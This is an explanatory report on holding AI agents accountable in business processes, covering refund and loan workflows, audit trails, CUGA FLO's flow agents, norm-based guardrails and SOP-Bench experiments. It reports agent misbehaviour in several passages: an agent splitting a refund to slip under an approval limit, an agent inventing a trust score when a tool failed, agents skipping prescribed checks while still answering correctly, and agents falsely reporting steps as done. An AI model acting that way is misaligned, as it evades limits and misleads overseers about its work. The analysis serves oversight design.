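# Process models, decision points and audit trails as means of holding AI-driven actions to account

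## Accountability, process models, decision points and audit trails explained

Organisations let software approve loans, deny insurance claims, pay refunds and change live computer systems on their behalf. Some of this software follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote, and some runs on a language model, an AI system that works with text and can also operate other programs. Either way, a customer, a manager or a court may later ask why a particular action happened and who answers for it.

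Three tools from ordinary administration are relevant to that question. A process model is an explicit description of the steps of a piece of work, their permitted order and the conditions for each branch. A decision point is a defined place in the process where a rule, a model or a person determines what happens next. An audit trail is a record that others can use to establish later who did what, on what basis and with what authority.

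Process models, decision points and audit trails are older than the AI systems they now have to govern. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, describe how offices began with standard operating procedures (written instructions for a routine task), checklists and paper forms. Workflow systems that track each item of work came later, followed by systems in which a company designs the process model and separate software carries it out. AI agents, which can choose their own next step, are the most recent addition.

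### Accountability needs someone to answer to

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition is easy to apply to a bank or a shop.

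Accountability here has a narrower meaning than in everyday usage. People also call an official accountable as a compliment, meaning roughly that the official is fair and open. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is this complimentary sense, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an institutional arrangement. The mechanism is much easier to check for because it requires a forum with the power to question.

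A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The consequences can be a fine, a dismissal, bad publicity or a veto that blocks the decision. The forum need not impose them itself. Bovens points out that many ombudsmen can only expose a failing and recommend a remedy, leaving it to a parliament to press the minister. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

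A record alone does not create accountability. If a shop publishes every refund decision on its website, nobody has to read the page, and the shop owes no reply to anyone who does. Bovens makes the same point about open government, where transparency can give a forum the information it needs but does not guarantee that any particular forum will look at it. A log file on a company server does even less to create accountability, since outsiders may not know it exists. The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping, and Bovens traces its roots to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Even then, the count was read by someone with power over the people who gave it.

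Control also differs from accountability. An employer can direct conduct in advance through orders, incentives or rules without anyone having to explain anything. A payment system that rejects every refund above $100 controls the clerk at the till but doesn't hold anyone to account. For Bovens, accountability is one form of control and works mostly after the fact, although people who expect questions later tend to adjust their behaviour beforehand. Process models are mainly used for control and audit trails mainly for later review, so an organisation can be strong in one and have almost nothing of the other.

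When several people contribute to a decision, an outsider struggles to work out who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its most senior person, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the proportional approach the most morally defensible, but it also depends most on good records. In an automated refund, the contributors may include the manager who set the spending limit, the engineer who connected the payment system, the supervisor who clicked "approve" and the company that supplied the AI model.

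Bovens's actors are people and organisations, so an AI model cannot be one. Software can produce an explanation on request, but it cannot suffer from a fine or a ruined career. The duty to answer therefore has to rest with a person or organisation behind it.

### A refund drawn as a process

The usual notation for process models is *Business Process Model and Notation* (BPMN), published by the Object Management Group, a computer industry standards consortium. It uses a small set of shapes. A rounded rectangle is a task, a unit of work that the model does not break down further. An arrow, called a sequence flow, shows which task comes next. A diamond is a gateway, where paths split or join. Long bands called lanes group the tasks, often by the department or role that performs them.

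In BPMN a simple refund process at an online shop would run like this:

1. A customer asks for a refund, which starts the process.
2. Software looks up the order.
3. Software applies the refund rules and picks a route.
4. A gateway sends the case down exactly one of three paths: pay, ask a supervisor, or refuse.
5. On the supervisor's path the process waits until a person allows or declines the refund. A second gateway then sends the case on to payment or to refusal.
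6. Software makes the payment or records the refusal and tells the customer, which ends the process.

Step 5 is an approval step, a decision point at which everything stops until a person allows or refuses the action.

OMG uses an imaginary token to define how such a diagram behaves. The start of the process creates the token, which travels along the arrows and must finish at an end point. At an exclusive gateway, the kind in step 4, it can take only one of the outgoing paths. In the refund diagram, every route from the order lookup to the payment passes through the rules. If the rules send a refund to the supervisor, no route bypasses the supervisor.

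A diagram can show that a large refund needs approval before payment, but whether the shop enforces this depends on whether software runs the model. OMG separates executable processes, which are detailed enough for software to run, from non-executable ones, which people draw to document how work goes and which typically leave out the formal conditions at each branch. The two can look identical when drawn. A process engine is software that runs an executable model and starts each step only when the model's conditions for it are met. In a shop that uses one, the payment task for a large refund does not start until the approval has arrived, whereas a diagram that only documents the process cannot stop somebody from starting the payment without approval.

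BPMN covers the order of work. Business rules are outside its scope, and for those there is a companion standard, OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2026), or DMN. Its best-known element is the decision table. The shop's refund rules fit into three rows:

| Rule | Refund amount | Days since delivery | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 or less | 30 or fewer | Pay |
| 2 | More than $100 | 30 or fewer | Ask a supervisor |
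| 3 | – | More than 30 | Refuse |

A rule matches when the facts of the case satisfy every input cell in its row. A dash means the input is irrelevant, so rule 3 refuses a late request whatever the amount. A request for $180, made 12 days after delivery, matches only rule 2.

OMG defines two properties that let people check such a table before using it. A table is complete if it covers every possible combination of inputs. It has a "unique" hit policy if no two rules can match the same case. A small change in wording can break either property. If rule 2 were changed to "$100 or more", a refund of exactly $100 would match two rules with different results. If rule 1 were instead changed to "less than $100", the same refund would match no rule. A careful reader would spot either error at once in a three-row table, but in a paragraph of policy prose it can go unnoticed for years.

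The table also helps to show where a decision happens. The choice is made in the task that applies the table, and the gateway after it only routes the case according to the result. OMG reserves the term "decision point" for a point modelled as a task that applies business rules. If the term also covers decisions made by people, the refund process has two decision points, and they spread responsibility differently. Whoever wrote rule 1 decided thousands of small refunds in advance, while the supervisor decides refunds one at a time. DMN lets a company link a decision to the policy document behind it and to the organisational unit that owns it, so a reviewer who disagrees with the $100 limit can find out who was responsible for it.

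### What the refund leaves behind

As the $180 refund moves through the process, the software writes an event log. Each event in such a log, as RWTH Aachen's *event data* explains, refers to a case, an activity and a point in time. The events of one case, in order, form its trace. Here is the trace of refund R-1042, with an extra column for who or what performed each step:

| Case | Activity | Time | Performed by |
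|---|---|---|---|
| R-1042 | Request received | 09:02:10 | Web form |
| R-1042 | Order looked up | 09:02:11 | Order system |
| R-1042 | Route chosen: ask a supervisor | 09:02:11 | Rules service |
| R-1042 | Refund approved | 11:47:30 | User m.ortiz |
| R-1042 | Payment sent | 11:47:32 | Payment system |
| R-1042 | Customer notified | 11:47:33 | Email system |

A reviewer can see from these six lines that the approval came from the account m.ortiz, a little under three hours after the request and before the payment. The steps also follow the diagram. Software can confirm this through conformance checking, which compares a trace with a process model to find missing, extra or misplaced steps.

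The gaps in the log matter more. Each line records when a step finished but not when it started, so the reviewer cannot separate waiting from working. The entry would be the same whether Ortiz spent an hour reading the customer's correspondence or two seconds pressing the button. The log does not show what was on the screen, the reason for approval, or which version of the rules was in force that morning, and it does not prove that Ortiz was at the keyboard. It also omits the amount paid, although many real logs include such details in extra columns.

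Some facts are not in the trace. If the customer never sent the goods back, or the shop reversed the refund a month later, that information is probably in another system under another number. An outcome-linked audit trail would link it to the approval. The choice of case number also hides some patterns. R-1042 looks routine when events are grouped by refund, but grouping them by customer might show that it was the ninth refund to one address since spring.

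James Alan Miller, an editor at the trade publication TechTarget, distinguishes an ordinary audit trail from a "decision trail". The first records what happened, when, under which user and with what approval. A decision trail adds the evidence that was available, how the AI interpreted it, what the human reviewer saw and changed, which rule applied and who owned the final decision. Miller's "audit trail" is close to a bare event log, and his "decision trail" is close to an audit trail in the full sense defined above. His examples come from hiring, where a recruiter may make the final choice from a summary and a score without ever opening the interview transcript. A log of that choice would correctly name the recruiter but omit most of what influenced the decision.

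He also notes that a dashboard can show that an agent completed a step, but "cannot prove that the agent should have completed that step". Extra columns don't remove this limit, because somebody still has to compare the step with a rule and then judge whether the rule was any good.

### When an AI agent does the work

So far, people or ordinary software have carried out every step. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in general as running in a loop in which they observe their surroundings, reason about what would serve their goal, and act.

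An agent acts through tool calls. The shop's developers might give it three tools, one to look up an order, one to ask a supervisor and one to send a refund. When the model's output names a tool and supplies the details (refund, order number, $180), the surrounding program carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next step. Many developers connect agents to tools and data through a widely used standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Dumas and colleagues note that tools offered through MCP come with descriptions of what they do, which an outside agent can use. The developers still have to build in a rule somewhere that approval comes before a refund, because connecting the refund tool through MCP does not by itself impose one.

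They often put it in the prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions. The three rows of the decision table become a sentence or two telling the model to pay refunds up to $100 within 30 days of delivery, ask a supervisor about anything larger, and refuse late requests. A capable model will usually follow this. But the instruction is now no more binding than the poster on the wall, because nothing outside the model prevents a different sequence.

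The sequence of steps can also vary between runs. In one run, the agent may look up the order, ask the supervisor and pay. In another, given a differently worded complaint, it may take the delivery date from the customer's message and skip the lookup. It could also split a $180 payment into two of $90, each within the limit as written, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Such functional uncertainty comes with reliance on language models, and Calvanese and colleagues warn that it is hard to test and debug.

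Companies accept the uncertainty because an agent can often find a sensible way to handle a situation nobody foresaw. Dumas and colleagues observe that an automated system with fixed rules must stop or call for help in such a situation. For example, no row of the table covers a customer who wants a refund on half of a damaged gift set. Calvanese and colleagues distinguish automation, which executes a predefined workflow exactly as specified, from autonomy, in which the agent chooses how to act. They want autonomy inside a "frame" of process constraints and goals. They leave it as an engineering choice how tight the frame should be and whether it should consist of instructions to the model or software around it. That choice matters a great deal for accountability because a controlled execution path, a sequence of steps that software outside the AI enforces, holds even when the model's output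 is wrong.

People who manage business processes have asked for limits of this sort. Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, interviewed 22 of them from various industries. The interviewees wanted audit logs, defined roles and human oversight of critical decisions. They also wanted agents to have more freedom on low-risk work, such as preparing data, than on changes to systems. None had practical experience with such agents, so the interviews are evidence of what practitioners expected to need, not of whether the measures work.

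Asking for logs is the easy part, because developers of agents nearly always keep some. A debugging log may hold the text that went into the model, the tool calls, the error messages and the time each call took. It is meant to help the people who built the system find faults, and its design tends to reflect that. Entries may be grouped by chat session when the reviewer needs everything about one refund. The developers may delete them after a few weeks to save storage. The log may include the prompt but not record who approved its wording. The team whose work is in question can often edit the file.

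An audit trail has a different reader, someone outside the team who may read it a year later and has no reason to trust it. For R-1042, that reader would want the case number on every tool call, the version of the rules in the prompt, the material Ortiz saw before approving, and evidence that Ortiz had the authority to approve $180. The reader would also want some assurance that nobody has altered the file, which a tamper-evident record is designed to give by exposing later changes. In some fields, the law requires companies to keep logs. An agent's own account of why it paid is a poor substitute for these records because it is also model output, and the reviewer needs the order data and the approval itself to check it.

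### What the three devices have to prove

The case for using process models, decision points and audit trails with AI systems depends on three claims, and it is easy to assume that if one holds, the others do too.

One claim is that a process model can constrain what an AI system does. Testing this means trying to get $180 from the shop without an approval, many times and in many ways, and counting how often it works. A model that passes has kept the steps in order, but it may still have applied a bad rule, because a process engine runs an unfair refund policy as reliably as a fair one.

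Whether a decision point can place responsibility on someone depends on the people involved and their working conditions. Ortiz's name in the log shows that the process reached a human, but to hold Ortiz responsible in any serious sense, a forum would also need to know whether Ortiz had the information to judge the request, the time to read it and the freedom to refuse. If a supervisor must clear hundreds of requests in a morning, an approval step may do little more than identify someone to blame.

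The remaining claim is that a record can support later review. The natural test is to give the trail to an outsider months later and ask them to reconstruct the decision and its outcome. A trail can fail because entries are missing, because the identifiers in two systems do not match, or because nobody linked the payment to the complaint that followed. Even if the trail passes, the shop is not held to account when the customer has no way to demand the file and no auditor or court ever opens it.

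## A loan approval process that calls AI agents at fixed points

A bank that already runs its lending through a process engine can bring in AI agents without handing the process over to them. The engine keeps control of the order of steps and consults an agent only where somebody has marked a place for one. Fournier and Limonad (2026), in *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, describe a design of this kind, IBM's CUGA FLO, and demonstrate it on applications for personal loans. (BPM stands for business process management, the discipline of designing and running such processes.)

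CUGA FLO is meant to combine an engine's fixed order with an agent's ability to handle unforeseen cases. The engine moves each case along to a marked point, then pauses and sends an agent a description of the case through MCP. When the agent replies, the engine acts on the reply and resumes.

### Nodes, flows and three kinds of agent

Fournier and Limonad write the process model as a graph, Pm = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes (start and end points, tasks and gateways) and E is the set of flows, the arrows between nodes. The loan model has three tasks (Check Credit, Give Loan and Send Rejection), a gateway that chooses between the last two, and another gateway where the paths merge.

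The state of a case in progress, Ps, labels every task as pending, active, on hold, completed or halted. The history, Ph, lists the elements the case has passed through, in order. The model, state and history make up the process knowledge, P = (Pm, Ps, Ph), which the engine sends to an agent every time it consults one. So an agent checking credit can see that the gateway comes next and that no loan has been issued yet.

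A task agent carries out one task. It is defined as (t, C_T, P, Ts, λ), where t is the task, C_T the policies that apply to it, P the process knowledge, Ts a set of tools, and λ the language-model agent that does the reasoning. The policies are plain text documents given to the model as instructions.

A decision agent has nearly the same definition but belongs to a gateway, and it must call a tool named cond_eval before it reasons about which branch to take. The tool puts the case's current values into the gateway's condition and computes the answer in ordinary code, so a score of 0.6625 against the condition "score > 0.6" gives "true" every time. The model then receives that answer along with the decision policy and names a branch, and the software checks that the branch exists. The formal model does not require the agent to follow the computed answer, so a language model could receive "true"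 and still choose the other branch.

The flow agent is the only one that can change the route. It acts at hooks, which are arrows where the engine stops before entering the next node. At each hook the agent answers with one of seven interventions:

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| CONTINUE | Follow the arrow as drawn |
| SKIP_NODE | Skip the next step |
| SKIP_TO | Jump to any remaining task |
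| SWAP_NODES | Exchange two steps |
| TERMINATE | End the process |
| REMOVE_NODE | Take a step out of the process |
| ADD_NODE | Insert a new step |

A function φ labels each intervention as permitted or prohibited for a given process. After the agent answers, software outside the language model checks the answer against φ and replaces any prohibited intervention with a default such as CONTINUE. The loan configuration permits CONTINUE, SKIP_TO and TERMINATE and prohibits SWAP_NODES and SKIP_NODE. It omits REMOVE_NODE and ADD_NODE, although φ is supposed to label every available intervention. A bank would want to settle this before using the system, because those two interventions rewrite the process while a case is running.

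### Two loan applications

A task agent calculates a credit score between 0 and 1 for applicant 23, weighting payment history at 35%, debt relative to income at 30%, length of credit history at 15%, and credit mix and recent enquiries at 10% each. The score is 0.6625. The agent's policy bars it from approving or rejecting the loan, since the gateway makes that decision. At the gateway, code compares 0.6625 with 0.6 and takes the "yes" path. The gateway calls the language model only when the score is missing or the loan is large, so it doesn't use the model here. The flow agent then reads the policy of a hook on the "yes" path, finds nothing against the applicant and returns CONTINUE. Another task agent makes the loan and sets loan_granted to true.

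Applicant 4321 has a better score and receives a refusal:

| Step | Who or what decided | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Check Credit | Task agent, under the credit policy | Score of 0.82 |
| Credit gateway | Code, comparing 0.82 with 0.6 | "Yes" path chosen |
| Hook on the "yes" path | Flow agent, under a policy that bars applicant 4321 | SKIP_TO Send Rejection, with the reason "regulatory_policy_restriction" |
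| Send Rejection | Task agent, under the rejection policy | Refusal on regulatory grounds, with no mention of the score |

CUGA FLO records the path of each case, the output of every task and the choice made at every gateway and hook, and labels each entry with the identifier of its element in the diagram. For applicant 4321, the gateway's entry is "yes" but the loan was refused, so a reviewer who looked only at gateway decisions would get the case wrong. With the hook's entry as well, the reviewer can see that the applicant passed on credit but failed on a separate rule, and can open the policy document behind each.

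No person takes part in either run, and European law limits the use of such fully automated decisions for credit. As with the refund rules, people made their decisions in advance, when they set the threshold at 0.6 and wrote the restriction on applicant 4321. The audit trail leads to the documents that contain these rules, but the fields that Fournier and Limonad list for the record don't include an author or approver.

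Staff can also edit the policies at any time, and edits take effect immediately, even for cases already under way. Fournier and Limonad count this as an advantage over ordinary engines, where a new exception means changing the model and releasing the new version. But a release is also a decision point, where somebody usually has to approve the change. A bank that does without releases needs another place to approve policy changes, and it has to store the policy version with each case.

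The policy raises the threshold to 0.75 for loans above 50,000, but the coded condition still compares the score with 0.6. If someone with a score of 0.7 asks for 60,000, the code returns "true" and the language model has to apply the higher threshold and refuse. This seems the wrong way round, because it leaves the larger loans to a language model while code settles the smaller ones. A short decision table would handle both. The hook similarly uses a language model to check whether an applicant's number is 4321.

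Fournier and Limonad call the workflow a small illustrative example, so it would be unfair to judge it as a real bank's design. But their only evidence is these two runs and a table of ticks and crosses comparing several approaches. They report no error rates, repeated trials or measured comparison with an ordinary engine or an unconstrained agent. The runs show that the parts work together, but not how often the agents would follow their policies, which Fournier and Limonad acknowledge is beyond the design's direct control.

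### A valid score can still be a bad judgement

The engine can confirm that the credit check ran before the gateway and returned a number between 0 and 1, but it can't confirm that the number is accurate. It would accept either 0.82 or 0.28 for the same applicant, and it would also accept 0.82 for someone with years of unpaid bills.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) give an example from drug manufacturing in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, where a language model might classify the severity of a contamination incident. A process engine can verify that the model gave an answer and that it is "minor", "major" or "critical", but not that it is right. Older process systems couldn't verify this either, but it mattered less because a trusted person or a predictable script did the work, whereas a language model can produce a well-formatted answer that is wrong.

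Rombach and colleagues still want the engine to determine which steps are available. They call this compliance by construction. It makes wrong sequences, missing approvals and skipped steps impossible, so later checks have fewer kinds of error to catch. For the remaining errors, they describe a trade-off between how easily software can verify a condition and how much checking it catches. The conditions a bank most wants, such as "the score reflects this person's finances", are hard to verify.

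Since the credit policy fixes the five weights, the bank could ask the agent for five component scores and calculate the weighted sum in code. That would remove arithmetic errors and let a reviewer see which component drove the result, but it would not help if the agent had misread the payment history.

A language model's explanation of credit risk can pass a format check and still be wrong. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a language model received figures for how much each factor raised or lowered a borrower's predicted risk, and wrote an explanation. The text was fluent and put the borrower in the correct risk band, but three of its four checkable statements were backwards. It said that the borrower's age, income and plan to fund a venture increased the risk, when the figures showed that all three lowered it. This is one worked case, so it doesn't show how common the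 fault is.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) has far more data, with 267,936 evaluations by four small open models based on real mortgage applications. The models' reasons for denials matched the actual lenders' reasons poorly. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably reduce racial disparities, and across the models they widened the disparity in use of the vague reason "Other". Stronger models may do better, but an engine that checks only for valid codes would always accept "Other", because it is a valid code.

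A more cautious arrangement gives a person the means to notice such faults. *CredWise* (2026), an academic prototype for assessing credit risk, keeps the prediction, the explanation and the relevant lending policy as separate, traceable items and leaves the decision to a human reviewer. A reviewer who has time can then compare the explanation with the figures.

### When the agent can change the route

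Fournier and Limonad say that the order of activities in the model "cannot be violated", and that the engine makes non-conforming execution physically impossible. But they also let the flow agent skip, swap, remove and add steps. Both can be true only in the weak sense that the engine runs the process as the agent last amended it.

That is a weaker guarantee than in the refund diagram, where every route to the payment passed through the rules. A hook with permission to use SKIP_TO lets the agent jump from that point to any task that has not yet run, even though the diagram shows no arrow for the jump. This does little damage in the loan example because the hook comes after the credit check. If a bank placed a hook before the check, the same permission would let the agent jump straight to Give Loan. The function φ would not prevent this, because it permits or prohibits a type of intervention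 regardless of where the jump lands. A list of permitted destinations would prevent it.

The default also needs attention. Suppose the flow agent correctly decides to stop the loan to applicant 4321 but answers SKIP_NODE, which the loan process prohibits. The software drops the answer and, if the default is CONTINUE, the case proceeds to Give Loan. Continuing preserves the order of steps but puts the bank's money at risk. It would be better to pause so a person can decide. CUGA FLO has a tool that lets agents ask a user questions, but neither loan run includes such a question.

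Another remedy is to attach the condition to the payment. CUGA FLO requires the loan agent to verify approval before paying, but only through an instruction in a policy document. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) found in simulated banking work that a check tied to a stage of the process could fail when software misjudged the stage. The same check let no unauthorised change through when it was applied to the actions that change records. The tools available at each step also matter, because a credit-checking agent that had the payment tool could pay out before the engine reached the gateway.

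The simplest option is to give up flow agents. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system, SemTalk, in which agents work inside individual tasks while code evaluates every gateway. The process then runs as the diagram shows, but it can adapt only in ways its designers drew.

### Binding agents by goals and norms

Some researchers think the step list is the wrong thing to enforce. In their 2026 manifesto on agentic business process management, Calvanese and colleagues separate an operational frame, which sets out how to do the work, from a normative frame, which sets out what an agent must, may and must not do. Fournier and Limonad, who co-wrote the manifesto, present CUGA FLO as an implementation of it, with the graph as the operational frame and the policies as the normative frame. So the disagreement is mostly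 about how much to rely on each frame.

The manifesto's example is a university assignment that arrives late. A norm requires the agent to reject it. An operational frame might add steps for looking up the student, recording the details in a database, and sending an email. Calvanese and colleagues suggest replacing all three steps with one prohibition, that the agent must not delete the rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent can then send the email and record the details in either order. The prohibition is more useful to a reviewer because it specifies what matters. Under the step list, sending the email before updating the database would count as a deviation even though it harmed nobody.

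A list of steps already contains norms. *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026) builds on Natschläger's formal result that a task on every path through a diagram is an obligation, and a task on only one branch of an exclusive gateway is a permission. In the loan process, Check Credit is obligatory and Give Loan is permitted. But the diagram doesn't include the purpose of the process. *Autonomy in Business Process Execution*, by Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, argues that an agent that chooses its own steps needs explicit goals as well as norms, because it has to plan towards something.

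In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically, using a travel expense process. A traveller submits a claim and labels it customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing claims and can approve the claim, deny it or ask for a new submission. A manager approves or denies internal claims. The traveller's goal is approval. The handler's goal is to approve well-documented claims and to deny or send back the rest, while the manager may decide either way.

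A strategy, σ, is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every possible history of the case. The organisation defines each agent's guardrail as a set of allowed strategies, Σ. A history complies if at least one strategy in Σ could have produced it. Suppose the handler approves a claim with poor documents. Before the approval, the history was consistent with allowed strategies that would deny the claim or send it back. After it, no allowed strategy fits, because approval ends the process. The breach can therefore be traced to the handler's approval. Conformance checking against the diagram would find nothing wrong, because the diagram allows approval.

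Explicit goals also help a designer predict gaming. De Giacomo and colleagues show that a traveller who expects the handler to deny weak claims will label them internal and try the manager instead. Nothing in the process verifies the traveller's label, so these claims would still follow the diagram.

The method relies on somebody knowing whether the documents were good. This is a fact that every agent can observe in the mathematics, but in an office it is a judgement. If a language model makes that judgement badly, the monitor will compare the handler's conduct with a false record. Goals and norms do not remove the limit that Rombach and colleagues describe.

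Building the monitor can also require a lot of computation. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the time grows as an exponential of an exponential in the size of the process description and the goals. If the work took exactly 2^(2^n) steps, increasing n from 5 to 6 would raise the number of steps from about 4 billion to about 18 quintillion. Small processes may still be manageable, and most of the computation happens at the start, when software builds the monitor. After that, the time needed to check a case grows only in proportion to the length of its history.

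*A Formal Framework for Declarative Agentic AI in Business Process Analysis* (Azarijafari, Mich and Missikoff, 2026) presents an intermediate approach in which people describe the agents, goals and objects, and software generates the workflow from those descriptions. A reviewer could then check a case against both a purpose and a list of steps.

Identifying the software agent that broke a rule still leaves the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. Calvanese and colleagues call this a "responsibility gap" and leave it to further research.

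### Cases that nobody drew

The practical argument for flexible agents is that real work seldom follows the process diagram. *An empirical investigation of different classifiers, encoding and ensemble schemes* (Tama, Comuzzi and Ko, 2020) describes a log of 13,087 applications for financial products at a large institution. The applications followed 4,366 different sequences of events, and the 1,748 most common sequences covered 80% of the applications. The other 2,618 sequences covered the remaining applications, of which there were roughly 2,617, so about one application in five took a path that no other application took.

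Figures like these depend heavily on how much detail a log records. The log has 36 types of event, and swapping the order of two status changes produces a new sequence. *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) uses a Dutch institution's loan log with only 10 types of activity, in which 31,509 applications followed 102 sequences. The comparison is rough because the logs are different, but a bank can make its cases look more regular by recording less about them. A coarse model will cover nearly every case but give a reviewer little to work with, while a detailed one will treat many ordinary applications as exceptions.

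A simple process model can omit common outcomes. *Defining Cases and Variants for Object-Centric Event Data* (2022) examines a loan log in which 11% of cases, more than 3,000, followed one pattern: the institution sent an offer, a phone call took place, and then the application and the offer were both cancelled. The CUGA FLO loan diagram doesn't include this outcome, because every loan in it is either granted or rejected.

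Fournier and Limonad argue that hooks will extend automation to the rare cases that staff now handle outside the system, because a policy can describe a kind of situation without listing every path. Their demonstration does not test this, since somebody knew about applicant 4321 in advance, wrote the number into a policy and put a hook in the right place. An ordinary engine could have handled the same case with one more branch.

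A fairer test would give the flow agent situations that its policy does not mention, have experienced loan officers judge the results, and cover what happens afterwards. Calvanese and colleagues distinguish adaptation, a change to one running case, from evolution, a lasting change to the process. They suggest that adaptations that keep working should become candidates for the permanent model. This is accountable only if someone reviews the adaptations and approves the new rule. Otherwise, an agent's improvisation can become bank policy without anyone deciding that it should.

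Until then, the default determines what happens to an unfamiliar case. The loan hook's policy names one applicant and returns CONTINUE for everyone else, so an applicant with a good score and a problem that nobody wrote down gets the loan.

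## Releasing procedures to AI agents one step at a time

The loan runs in CUGA FLO did not show how much a process engine changes the behaviour of the agents it calls. Measuring that takes many trials in which the same agent handles the same cases under looser and tighter control. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reports 15,475 such trials, in which an AI agent either received an entire standard operating procedure in its prompt or received the same procedure one step at a time from a server.

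When agents received the steps one at a time, they followed the procedures more often and almost never reached a correct answer by skipping the prescribed work. But the three more capable models gave fewer correct answers overall, and each trial cost more than twice as much.

### The same procedure, whole or in steps

The procedures come from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a public set of business tasks for testing agents. Industry experts drafted the procedures, a language model refined the wording and generated tools, case data and correct answers, and the experts checked the results. The tasks include classifying dangerous goods, registering patients and verifying a business before a company deals with it. The tools are simulations, so when an agent requests a licence check, it receives an answer stored in advance for that case.

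Agents often fail at these tasks. In tests for the first version of SOP-Bench, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) saw average success rates of 27% and 48% for two kinds of agent. When a tool for calculating a user's trust score failed, one agent made up a number between 0 and 100. On the larger 2026 version, the best combination of model and agent averaged 72%. Newer models did not always do better. In one type of agent, Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 69% and its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 63%.

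Some of the difficulty comes from how procedures are written. Nandi and colleagues cite a real clinic's procedure in which staff must verify a patient's insurance at two separate steps, with no explanation of how to do it or why it is done twice. An experienced clerk can fill such gaps. Schabert and Peters therefore rewrote the SOP-Bench procedures before testing anything else. They adopted the internet standards convention that MUST marks a requirement and MAY an option, and they specified the exact tool for each step, the thresholds for each decision and how to handle unusual cases.

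The rewriting had a larger effect than the step-by-step release. In a preliminary study with one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the rewriting raised the share of correct answers from 61% to 83%. Splitting the rewritten text into steps then lowered the share to 78%. Adding the capitalised keywords without the other details made almost no difference.

Both arms of the main experiment used the rewritten text. In one arm, the agent had the whole procedure and could read ahead, reorder the steps and correct itself. In the other, the agent called a tool named run_sop, received one instruction, carried it out, reported the result and received the next. The PyPI package *sop-mcp*, which also has a tool named run_sop, shows how such a loop can work. Each call contains the number of the current step and a field called step_output, which the agent fills in itself.

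This is looser control than a process engine provides. The server controls what the agent can read, but it relies on the agent to report when a step is complete. An agent could report a licence check that it never ran, and the server would move on to the next step. Schabert and Peters avoided this problem in their measurements by using a separate log of the tool calls. A company that wanted to audit such an agent would need a similar log.

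They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download: the small Ministral 3 8B, the larger DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the group. Each model attempted each task once in each arm.

### How to count a right answer reached the wrong way

Suppose that a procedure for verifying businesses prescribes four tools, which check registration, licences, tax identity and sanctions. An agent handles ten cases:

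| Cases | Prescribed tools the agent called | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Two or more of the four | 6 |
| 3 | One or none | 2 |

Ordinary scoring gives the agent 80%, for eight correct answers out of ten. Schabert and Peters separate the two rows by coverage, the share of the expected tools that the agent used. If N is the set of expected tools and C is the set that the agent called, coverage is |C ∩ N| / |N|. A trial counts as adherent when coverage is at least 0.5, so adherence here is 70%.

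A grounded success is a correct answer in an adherent trial, and six of the ten trials (60%) meet this definition. The other two correct answers are ungrounded. They make up 20% of all trials and 25% of correct answers, and the experiment's main results use both denominators.

Path consistency measures how predictable the agent is when it follows the procedure. If it called the tools in the same order in four of the seven adherent trials and in other orders in the remaining three, path consistency is 4/7, or 57%.

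### Correct answers without the checks

The clearest results come from SOP-Bench's business-verification task, Know Your Business. The agent has to look into a firm's registration, licences, tax identity, owners and possible sanctions, and then either approve the firm or escalate the case to a person. When the models had the whole procedure in the prompt, 31 to 49% of their correct answers were ungrounded. The counts, out of 90 cases for each model and arm, are these:

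| Model | Correct, whole procedure | Of these, ungrounded | Correct, step by step | Of these, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

Schabert and Peters write in their introduction that the agents reached these answers without calling any of the prescribed tools. But their measure includes any trial in which the agent called fewer than half of them.

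With only two possible outcomes, an agent can often be right by guessing, and the details of a case may hint at the answer. DeepSeek V3.2 was right in 81% of cases when given the whole procedure, while the best score Nandi and colleagues report for this task is 58%. The comparison is rough because the agents and the wording differed, but a company that looked only at accuracy would have seen a large improvement. Yet the agent skipped most of the checks in about half of the trials it got right.

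Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that an agent can often be left to choose its own steps as long as its result must pass a fixed check. In their example, an agent adds bank account number validation to a payment system. Different runs may produce different code, and the company can accept any version that passes the acceptance tests, uses only approved components and leaves the tests unchanged.

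They recommend this mainly where checking a result takes much less work than producing it. Business verification doesn't fit that condition, because to check an agent's "approve", someone has to look up whether the firm's owner is under sanctions, which is the step the agent skipped. The checks are also the evidence a bank would show to a regulator, so an approval without them is worth little even if it is correct.

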